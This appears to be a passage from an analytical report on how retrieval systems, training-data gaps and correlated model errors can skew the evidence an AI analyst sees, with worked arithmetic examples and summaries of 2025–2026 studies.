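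Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The encoder does the same with the question, and the search ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · c) ÷ (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the passage's. The term q · c is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |q| and |c| are the lengths of the two vectors. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the question is (0.8, 0.6), an estate agent's line about a "dry, flood-free cellar" is (0.6, 0.8), and the surveyor's phrase is (0, 1). All three have length 1, so the estate agent's line has a similarity to the question of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the surveyor's phrase has a similarity of 0.6.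 The estate agent's line ranks higher, even though only the surveyor looked at the wall.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a passage raise its retrieval score, using pairs of passages that differed in one respect and comparing their scores over 250 questions. The encoders gave higher scores to passages that were short, had the evidence at the start, or repeated the name in the question. Matching the question's exact spelling also raised the score, so a question about "Seyhun" matched a passage with that spelling better than the same passage with "Seyhoun". This could hurt retrieval from any file with many names transliterated from Arabic or Persian.

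In their hardest test, a passage without the answer had several of these advantages at once, and the encoders chose the passage with the answer less than 10% of the time. A language model did 34% worse with the passages the encoders preferred than with no passages at all. The encoders are now old, and the experimenters designed this test to defeat them, so 10% is not a normal success rate.

A single vector also limits which passages a search can return together. If three documents sit on a line and a search returns the two nearest to the question, no question can return the two outer documents without the middle one. Real vectors have far more dimensions, but Spitz (2026) notes in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* that most modern search models still cannot represent every possible combination of top results unless their vectors are large enough. An analyst might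 need two conflicting reports and find that no wording of the question returns both.

A passage can also be similar to a question without being evidence about it. Vargas and colleagues point out that training usually treats every passage without a "relevant" label as equally wrong, including passages that contradict the claim in the question, so an encoder may learn to treat contradicting passages as irrelevant. When they retrained an encoder called Contriever to distinguish the evidence in a trial report from the report's most subjective passages, recall in the top five results rose by 13 percentage points. The result shows that training affects what a search finds, but not how much of the gain came from contradicting passages.

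Finally, the system gives the model the top few passages, often five to 50, and leaves everything below the cut-off out of the file. Designers have reason to keep the number small, because a model may read less well when given more at once, as GPT-5.4 seemed to do in the test by Figalová and colleagues.

### Documents that searches seldom return

A document's retrievability is the chance that a search returns it at all. To measure it, researchers run a large set of questions and count how often the document appears near the top:

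retrievability = questions that return the document in the top k ÷ all questions

If the surveyor's note reaches the top ten for two questions out of 1,000, its retrievability is 0.002. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, measures how unequal these scores are across an archive. It is 0 if every document is equally easy to find and close to 1 if a few documents fill nearly all the top-ten places.

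In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) ran about 101,000 real Bing questions against 8.8 million passages, using a version of the measure that gives more credit for higher ranks. Five search methods had Gini coefficients between 0.39 and 0.47. BM25, a standard keyword method, was both the most unequal and the least accurate, so accuracy and equal access did not conflict here.

Some inequality is harmless, because a passage on a popular subject ought to appear more often. Chang and colleagues therefore also measured inequality within 5,000 groups of related questions. The average fell to about 0.3, but in the worst group it was between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the method. A few documents can therefore crowd out the rest on a particular subject even when average inequality is low.

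The same document can also be easy to find in one system and hard to find in another. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) notes that retrievability changes with the encoder even when the questions stay the same. An agency that replaces its search software may therefore change which evidence its analysts see, without adding or deleting any files.

In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for blind spots, which are people, places and things that a search tends to miss even when they are relevant. They took items with English Wikipedia pages and used related subjects for each from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, as queries. For instance, a query about Romanesque architecture should bring up a church that Wikidata links to that style. The church's opening paragraph on Wikipedia was ranked against 799 paragraphs that had no direct link to the query, and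 the church counted as found if its paragraph was in the top 50. An item's score is the share of its queries that find it.

Random selection would find an item about 6% of the time (50 ÷ 800). Contriever found the average item about 11% of the time, and newer encoders such as ReasonIR did considerably better. A good search on Romanesque architecture might not return every Romanesque church, but it should at least rank a church above unrelated paragraphs.

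The blind spots are partly predictable. For each of eight encoders, Taghavi and colleagues trained a small model to estimate an item's score from its vector alone. The correlations between estimated and measured scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, and the models placed 66% to 80% of items in the right band of low, middle or high. An agency could use such a model to list the names its search is likely to miss before anyone asks about them.

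On three sets of difficult search problems, the method flagged between 49% and 96% of the names in the documents, depending on the encoder and the problems. The remedy, ARGUS, looks up each flagged name in Wikipedia and adds a version of the document with a short explanation of who or what the name refers to, while keeping the original in the archive.

On a 100-point scale of ranking quality, ARGUS improved the top five results by 3.4 points on average and the top ten by 4.5. The gain depended on which names were explained. With one encoder, random text raised the score on a set of problems from 10.4 to 10.9, explaining every name raised it to 12.6, and explaining only the flagged names raised it to 13.9. All these scores are low, so many relevant documents still ranked badly after the repair.

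Retrieval has particular trouble with little-known names. Taghavi and colleagues cite earlier work in which vector search did far worse than keyword search on simple factual questions, and worked well mainly for names that were common in its training data. A junior militia commander is unlikely to appear often in that data or to have a Wikipedia page from which ARGUS could take an explanation. An agency would have to supply its own reference file, and anyone missing from that file would stay hard to find.

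### Preferences for AI-written, English and familiar sources

Some search models rank AI-written text higher than human-written text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with AI-written versions of the same content. The five models trained mainly on questions with labelled answers ranked the AI versions higher on average in every collection, although nine of the 70 differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose encoders and models trained without labels showed no consistent preference.

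Training on labelled answers seems to create the preference for LLM-generated text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of real questions with labelled passages. On a measure where positive scores mean a preference for human text, its score for the top result fell from +20 to −26 on one collection and from +18 to −23 on another.

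The reason for this preference is less certain. Huang and colleagues found that passages labelled as relevant, like AI-written ones, tend to be more fluent than the rest, so a model could learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. But the measured link between fluency and ranking was very weak, with correlations of about −0.02 to −0.03 between a passage's unpredictability and its score. Xion and Nejdl tested a similar explanation and found it predicted relevance little better than chance. Length does not explain the preference, which remained when Huang and colleagues lengthened the AI passages. They reduced it by choosing training examples more carefully, and also by removing part of each vector after training.

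An archive may well contain both a field report and an AI-written summary of it. If the summary ranks higher, the AI analyst reads the version that has lost some caveats. Summarising systems like OSIRIS could make such pairs common.

Language has a similar effect. Many systems use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the first search results. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers favour English and the language of the question. With one reranker, about 60% of the candidate documents were in those two languages. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) found that English documents often scored higher in the first search stage than documents in the question's own language.

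Part of this preference is reasonable. *MLAIRE* (2026) compared passages with the same meaning in different languages. When the question was not in English, models answered more accurately from a passage in the question's language than from an English one. So if two documents agree, it makes sense to return the one the model can answer from more accurately. The preference becomes a bias when the documents disagree, as a local newspaper and an English-language wire service might about who started a riot.

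Commercial AI search products can draw on a narrow range of sources. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked four of them between January and March 2026 on subjects such as telecommunications and property sales. A small number of websites received most of the citations. Concentration, measured by the Gini coefficient, averaged 0.72 and ranged from 0.67 for Perplexity to 0.78 for Google AI Mode.

A search product's ownership may also affect which sources it cites. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), 24% of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's AI search product, went to sites that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the study's baseline. Doubao cited sites owned by its parent company, ByteDance, at a similar rate. The same study found that 96% of the sources Qwen cited had Chinese titles, while about three quarters of those cited by ChatGPT, Google AI and Grok had English titles.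 The difference in language may suit each product's users, but that would not explain why Wenxin and Doubao cite their owners' sites so often.

These figures describe where citations go, not how good they are. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) warns that a site can receive many citations and still give weak support for a particular claim, and that counting by owner instead of by web address could change the results. The figures also come from products for ordinary consumers. A research agent that runs dozens of searches for one report may reach a wider range of sites, or may keep finding the same few if it depends on the same search engine.

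### How 3 to 1 becomes 12 to 1

Suppose an archive holds 150 documents that support a claim and 50 that oppose it, a ratio of 3 to 1. A search finds 20% of the supporting documents but only 5% of the opposing ones, perhaps because the query repeats the wording of the claim. It returns 30 supporting documents and, on average, 2.5 opposing ones, a ratio of 12 to 1.

An AI analyst then reads ten documents. If each is an independent draw at that ratio, the chance that the analyst sees unanimous support for a claim that a quarter of the archive's documents oppose is (12/13)¹⁰, or about 45%. In a fair sample from the archive, it would be (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%.

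Reading more documents solves only part of the problem. With 20 draws, the chance of seeing no opposition falls to 20%, but the file contains only about 1.5 opposing documents on average, where a fair sample would contain five. Doubling both recall figures would return twice as many documents in the same 12 to 1 ratio.

Overall recall hides this problem, just as it hides a gap between languages. Recall here is about 16%, but a search that found 16% of each side would have the same overall recall and preserve the 3 to 1 ratio.

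### When the model writes its own searches

An AI analyst with search tools chooses the wording of its queries, so its habits affect which documents it finds. People who have a theory tend to look for evidence that fits it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960.

In Wason's version, the player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to discover the hidden rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule is any three numbers in increasing order, but many people guess something like "even numbers that go up by two" and propose 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, which seems to confirm the guess. A player who proposes only sets that fit the guess will never discover the mistake. Proposing 1, 5, 6 would expose it, because that set doesn't fit the guess but still gets a yes.

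Jhaveri and colleagues gave models 80 such games with various rules and up to 45 turns in each. They tested eleven set-ups, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning. All eleven mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode proposed a set that contradicted its guess about one time in eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, did so about 40% of the time and found the rule in 73% of games. Models that tested against their guesses more often also found the rule more often.

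The experimenters then borrowed two instructions that help people in the same game. Under the first, the player takes a property of the last set and proposes its opposite. Under the second, the player looks for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. In the six set-ups with extended reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Without extended reasoning, the first instruction raised success from 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%.

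The three Qwen models found more rules when they reasoned at length, but they tested against their own guesses less often. Training worked better. Jhaveri and colleagues trained two Qwen models on games played with the first instruction. The models then did better even without the instruction, and they also improved at a different game, which involved working out which objects switch on a machine.

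Playing a number game is very different from searching an archive, and these models are older than those analysts would use now. Looking for confirmation is also not always a mistake. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a test that fits the guess can fail and correct it. But players always get a correct answer about the numbers they propose, while a document search returns whatever most resembles the query, so someone who searches for "evidence that the programme has restarted" will usually find something.

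The remedy also works for document searches. Suppose the AI analyst searches the archive of 200 documents again, this time for evidence against the claim, and finds 20% of the opposing documents and 5% of the supporting ones. If the two searches miss documents independently, together they find 24% of each side, or 36 supporting documents and 12 opposing ones, which matches the archive's ratio of 3 to 1. The second search has to be as good at finding opposing documents as the first was at finding supporting ones, and it won't be if it treats documents that contradict the claim as irrelevant.

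### Correcting a one-sided file

A file can mislead even if everything in it is true. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied how a slant in the retrieved documents passes into answers. They gave four open models questions with two equally acceptable answers, one from each of two political sides or one for each gender, and varied which side's documents appeared at each position in the file. The slant of the answers was roughly a weighted sum:

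slant of answers ≈ constant + w₁ × slant at position 1 + w₂ × slant at position 2 + …

The weights differ between models, and a few are negative, so a document in one of those positions pushes the answers in the opposite direction. This simple formula predicted the slant for new arrangements of documents in 17 of 24 settings. Two systems that return the same documents in a different order may therefore lead to different answers.

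*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 210 questions about contested issues, with true but one-sided documents added to the collection it searched. Each answer was scored +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. Without the added documents, the average score was +0.04. When they made up about 19% of the documents on a topic, the average moved to +0.37 if they supported the proposition and −0.33 if they opposed it. Even at 6%, the answers shifted noticeably both ways. Four other models shifted in the same directions, though one shifted only slightly when the added documents opposed the proposition.

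Yang and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, a small classifier labels the top 20 results as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. If a type is missing, the system looks further down the list, as far as rank 50. In the second, they told the model that its sources may be unbalanced and asked it to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides equally. The table gives the average scores with extra documents at 19%.

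| Correction | Extra documents in favour | Extra documents against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Instruction only | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Both | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The instruction alone did little, because the model still had the same one-sided documents. Balancing the documents removed most of the slant, and combining the two corrections removed nearly all of it. With the four other models, both corrections together left a slant of about +0.05 to +0.06 when the extra documents were in favour. The corrections did not seem to harm ordinary answers. In a collection without the extra documents, GPT-5.4 rated the corrected answers higher for covering the arguments (4.5 out of 5, up from 4.0) and about the same for accuracy.

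Yang and colleagues also tried a common method that picks documents whose content differs, though such documents can still all argue for the same side. The method let through slightly fewer of the one-sided documents than the balancing rule did, but when those documents opposed the proposition, it left a slant of −0.15, compared with +0.04 for balancing.

In roughly a quarter of the questions, the classifier mislabelled at least one of the five chosen documents. Balancing also depends on the search finding documents on both sides. If the opposing documents rank below 50, or nobody ever collected them, the rule fills the space with whatever ranks highest.

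### When the evidence really is lopsided

All 210 questions concerned issues with no generally accepted answer, so a neutral average was a sensible target. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that equal shares were right in their own test only because of how they had designed the questions. Most questions that reach an analyst do have a correct answer, such as whether a country has a hidden weapons programme, and the evidence may point strongly one way.

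Vargas and colleagues mention the question of whether lemon cures cancer. Suppose an archive holds 97 sound studies that find no benefit and three poor ones that report a cure. A balancing rule that found two of the three would give the model two studies on each side, with the added instruction to weigh them equally. If the model treated these four studies as a fair sample, it would report that the question is open. A milder version of this happens in the archive of 200 documents, where the search turns a 3 to 1 ratio into 12 to 1 and the rule then turns that into 1 to 1. Neither new ratio matches the archive, although the even split looks fair.

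Balanced documents are still useful for finding the best argument on each side, as long as nobody reads their number as a measure of support. The system could include a note on how it chose them, such as "two of 30 supporting documents and two of three opposing ones". This would at least stop the model from treating the even split as a finding. But the counts come from the search, so they suggest a ratio of 10 supporting documents to 1 opposing when the ratio in the archive is 3 to 1.

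Recovering the true ratio requires knowing the recall for each side. If recall is 20% for supporting documents and 5% for opposing ones, dividing 30 by 0.20 and 2.5 by 0.05 gives 150 and 50. A random sample of the archive could supply a rough estimate without relying on the search. If the 200 documents are part of an archive of 10,000, a reader who checks 400 at random will find about six that support the claim and two that oppose it. Eight documents are too few to distinguish 3 to 1 from 1 to 1 with any confidence, but the reader would usually learn that some documents oppose the claim, since the chance of drawing none is only about 13%.

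Even the true ratio of supporting to opposing documents may be a poor guide to the weight of the evidence. If 140 of the 150 supporting documents repeat one source, as many reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories repeated Curveball, the archive contains at most 11 independent reports in favour. If the 50 opposing documents come from 50 separate sources, the opposing answer has better support, even though most of the archive contradicts it.

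## What training data leave out

An AI analyst's assessment always depends on its background beliefs from training as well as on the retrieved documents. Those beliefs determine how likely each explanation seems before any evidence comes in, what the analyst assumes when the documents leave something out, and what it considers too normal to mention.

Suppose two models read the same surveyor's note, "Brown line on north wall. No pump." The first model's training data on houses came mainly from estate agents' listings, in which one cellar in 50 has flooded. The second's came from insurance claims, in which one in three has. If such a line is four times as likely in a cellar that has flooded as in one that hasn't, the first model should put the chance of a past flood at about 8% and the second at 67%. The first may describe the line as old paint, and the second may call it a tide mark. The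 first probably won't mention the missing pump either, because cellars in listings seldom have one. Both estimates follow correctly from the training data, but neither set of data is a fair sample of houses. For example, people don't file insurance claims for dry cellars.

More evidence would bring the two closer. After three independent signs as strong as the brown line, they would reach 57% and 97%. Background beliefs therefore have the most influence when the file contains little evidence, which is also when gaps do the most harm.

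### Countries and languages with little text

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, mostly on population and health statistics. In English, the models averaged about 50% on Britain and the United States and 20% on Nigeria. The three strongest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, scored 66% to 79% on the two richer countries, but no model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language.

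The models' scores depended less on the language of the question than on the country it was about. Scores on questions about Nigeria were nine points lower on average in Yorùbá than in English, and letting the models answer the Yorùbá questions in English recovered only about two of those points. The models mostly lacked the facts. So did two small models that developers had adapted to African languages, which scored at most 15%.

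The gap is easy to miss because the same models can answer many other questions about Africa. Across all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 answered 98% of questions on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on official statistics. Anyone who tests it with a few capitals and presidents is likely to trust it too much on child mortality. An analyst needs such figures to judge what is normal. If a clinic reports that one child in ten in its district dies before the age of five, an analyst needs the national rate to judge whether that is unusual.

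The statistics are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, and Afolabi and colleagues suspect this is why models learn so few of them. They rule out an early training cutoff because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census than on a 2024 survey. But only three questions concern that census, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap using multiple-choice questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a region. All four scored 4 to 10 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English. An analyst who first translates a question into English may therefore lose access to some of what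 the model learned, although faulty translations could explain part of the difference. About 14% of the regional questions were too hard for the tested models as a group in both languages. Among countries with many questions, that share was highest in Ghana and Nigeria.

### Events after the cutoff

Training data end at a cutoff date, which can be recent. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gives June 2026 as the developers' stated cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7. But a model's knowledge can fade well before its stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), the older Llama-3.3-70B, with a stated cutoff of December 2023, did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, yet it claimed knowledge of facts up to early 2023. GPT-5 instead understated its knowledge.

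Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of such questions, while the much smaller Gemma 3-4B declined 13% and answered the rest.

Search should solve this problem if the model uses it. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired magazine asked ChatGPT about it and got the reply "That didn't happen." Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concludes that the cutoff alone can't explain the first answer, since nobody is likely to have retrained the model in two days. More probably, ChatGPT had not used its search tool the first time.

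The question about Maduro was directly about his capture, but a model is less likely to check an assumption that nobody mentions. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked eight frontier models with search tools whether certain people who had recently died were still alive. With high reasoning effort, the models almost always found out. They were then asked for recommendations for which the same people would once have been obvious choices. One request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword, a natural role for Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026. Accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points for people who had died, and by 15 for officials who had left their posts.

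In 13 of the 15 set-ups where Phukan and colleagues could follow the searches, the model never directly checked whether the person was alive in more than three quarters of the failures involving a death. The test includes only requests for which a model without a search tool named the dead person every time, so the figures apply to firm assumptions, which are the ones that matter here. A file about a ministry may never mention that the minister has changed, because everyone who wrote the documents already knew.

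### Results that nobody published

Suppose 20 teams test a drug that does nothing. One gets a positive result by luck and publishes it. Of the other 19 teams, only two publish their results. A model trained on the journals learns of one success in three trials, and its training data may repeat that success in dozens of news stories. A web search won't find the 17 unpublished results either, but a registry that lists trials when they begin would show that there were 20.

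Nobody seems to have measured directly how unpublished results affect a language model's beliefs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. This is an indirect hint that missing evidence matters, because one would expect the same error from models whose training text describes what happened far more often than what didn't. But the way people word forecasting questions could also produce it, as could training that rewards a definite answer.

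Spiro also compared the models with human forecasters. Before ChatGPT appeared, people's errors varied across subject areas in much the same way as the models' errors, which suggests that the models inherited some of them. The comparison covers only five subject areas, so the resemblance could be due to chance.

### Firms that did not survive

Survivorship bias arises when only the cases that lasted are available to study. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how it enters language models used in finance. The press focuses on active companies, so those that fail or quietly leave the stock market are scarce in training text. They are also scarce in tests that researchers build from old news, so those tests can't reveal the bias.

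Leaving failed firms out of training data can make returns look much better than they were. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 80 survive with an average return of 8%, while 20 fail and lose 60%. The average across all 100 is a loss of 5.6% (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 60), but a model trained only on the survivors would predict a gain of 8%. Its training data would also include many firms that missed a debt payment and recovered, but few that missed one and disappeared.

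Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only two (1.2%) discuss survivorship bias. That figure measures researchers' attention, not the size of the bias. On the bias itself, they cite experiments in which models favoured large companies when the evidence conflicted, and became more confident as company size increased. Large companies have usually survived for some time, but people also write more about them, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of survival.

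The same problem could affect an intelligence analyst who asks how often armed groups survive their leader's death, because groups that dissolved within weeks left little for anyone to write about.

### Whether several models check one another

A common precaution is to ask more than one model. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, suggest comparing GPT, Claude and open-source systems as a robustness check, much as researchers compare the labels two people give the same text. The check works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

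Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

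*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging which of two answers was better. Errors by models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as errors by different Gemini models. A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent opinions:

independent opinions = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Across all pairs of the six judges, ρ was 0.44, so together they were worth about 1.9 independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 for small models making rough numerical estimates, so thirty of them were worth 1.65 independent models.

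Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

shared false acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The terms p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims. In the invented example below, half of all claims are true, and each model accepts 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The correlations are real averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for open-weight models, 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

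| Who accepted the claim | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|
| One model | 18% |
| Two models from one family (ρ = 0.36) | 10% |
| Two models from different families (ρ = 0.26) | 9% |
| Two fully independent models (ρ = 0) | 5% |

A second model is worth having, but its family makes little difference. In tests using classifiers that read the models' internal activity, switching to a different family lowered shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

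Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all missed 5.2% of maths problems, more than twice the rate expected from the pairwise correlations. This finding rests on only 17 problems.

Some models seem to err independently. Across 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors was only 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. But in Spiro's forecasting test, older versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, so independence on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

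Similar training text would explain many of the shared errors. If a false story about a militia leader appears on a thousand websites and every developer trains on those websites, three models that repeat it amount to one source, like the reports that all came from Curveball. If no website mentions the leader, consulting a second model adds nothing. But none of these experiments establishes that training text is the main cause. Some questions are hard for any model, and a mistake in the answer key makes every correct model look wrong in the same way. Whatever the cause, agreement is weak evidence when models tend to make the same errors. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one model is wrong.

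### Preferences that survive rewording

An analyst can also put the same question to one model in different words. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,442 questions that have no right answer, using four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On about half the questions, a model gave the same answer at least two thirds of the time. Only a quarter of these answers persisted when the question came up in an everyday setting. Asked for a random popular butterfly, one model always chose the monarch, and it still did so 93% of the time when the butterfly was for something like a birthday invitation. The same model chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but only 13% of the time in an everyday setting.

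That model, Olmo 3, has public versions from each stage of its training. Most of the preferences that stay the same when a question is reworded were already present after pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text. So although rewording can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, a stable answer may only reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

These are preferences, though, not gaps in knowledge. A model that keeps choosing the monarch may know many other butterflies, and a model's opinion on taxes doesn't show which facts were missing from its training text. One way to tell a preference from a gap is to supply the missing information. If the model then gives the right mortality rate, it had lacked the figure. If it still recommends the same tax after reading every relevant study, missing text is a less likely explanation.

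### What documents and later training can change

Gaps in training matter less because current models usually give up a learned belief when a document contradicts it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and supplied a sentence with a wrong answer. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the wrong answer.

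| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence shown with the question | 98% | 99% |
| Model gave its own answer first | 84% | 85% |
| The same, well-known facts only | 71% | 72% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 6% | 8% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. The order also mattered, so a system that asks for a preliminary view before supplying the file makes that view harder to change. Because every sentence in this test was false, the high figures also point to a risk that a model able to correct an outdated belief after reading a good report may abandon a sound belief after reading a forged one.

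Facts that change over time may be harder to override with documents. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which documents were least persuasive on such facts, although these are the most likely to need correcting.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested newer models on facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. Search raised their accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points, but they often read only the short extracts on the results page. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its series, searched once, opened no pages and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. Across all the models, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened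 a page and cited it.

Two models accepted almost no outdated claims about sport once the right page was in the prompt. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 when it had to find the page itself and none when it was given the page. Gpt-oss-20b went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The smaller qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

Later training can also change background beliefs, but the measured effects are modest. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six small models further on newer text, then asked them about events later than that text. Five improved, and the average gain was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Vo and colleagues trained a model to vary its answers, preferences that survive rewording fell by 4.5 percentage points. Preferences that don't survive it fell by 10.3 points, but they were more than twice as common to begin with.

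A document corrects only the belief it addresses. A plumber's report that the brown line is rust would correct the model's belief about the line, but not its estimate of how often cellars flood. The document also has to exist. Nigeria's statistics are available, and Afolabi and colleagues expect that giving models access to official tables will help more than further pretraining. News reports cover most important events after a model's cutoff. For an unpublished trial or a forgotten company, there may be nothing to retrieve except an entry in a trial registry or an old stock exchange list, which at least shows that the trial or company existed.

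## Whether models notice that evidence is incomplete

An analyst can use a trial registry to see that studies are missing, but most evidence files come with no comparable record, so the analyst has to notice the gap unaided. That is harder than adjusting for a gap after someone has explained exactly how they filtered the evidence. People often fail even at the easier task, so their performance is a useful baseline for AI.

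### People who know what is missing

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid people for accurately estimating the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining draws that agreed with the guess, adding others only if fewer than three agreed. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

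In one round, participants who had guessed "above 100" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden draws had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate was (520 + 140) ÷ 6 = 110. The participants' mean estimate was about 119. A control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden draw had a mean estimate of about 110, so difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain the first group's overestimate.

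Enke measured how far each estimate ignored the hidden numbers:

neglect = (estimate − best estimate) ÷ (average of the visible numbers − best estimate)

A score of 0 means the person allowed fully for the hidden numbers, and 1 means the person averaged only the numbers on the screen. An estimate of 119 in this round scores 0.45. Of 224 people in three versions of the task, 150 were not close to the correct method, and 51 of those ignored the hidden numbers completely or almost completely. Few people consistently made a partial correction. Telling participants the right answer after each round did not help.

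When Enke asked people directly what the hidden kind of number would average, almost 80% answered correctly, so most of them could have done better. Harder arithmetic made neglect more common, even when the hidden numbers were just as easy to infer. Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers never came to mind. A one-sentence hint to pay attention to the draws not shown cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also reports strong selection neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's results.

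### When finding nothing justifies "no"

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models adjust their answers to how complete a file is. One question in its benchmark, CROWN-QA, asks whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The model sees three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The question has two versions, which differ only in the stated source of the titles. In one, the titles come from the conference's "master index", so the right answer is "no". In the other, they come from its "highlights digest", which may leave out many papers, so the right answer is "unknown".

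The general rule uses two scopes, S(q) for what the question asks about and S(E) for what the evidence covers:

"no" is justified if the evidence is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

The second condition matters because a source can be complete and still too narrow. For example, a full index of main-track papers isn't enough to answer a question about all tracks. CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of this kind, half with a partial source and half with a complete one that is too narrow. A model that always gives the same answer gets exactly half of the questions right.

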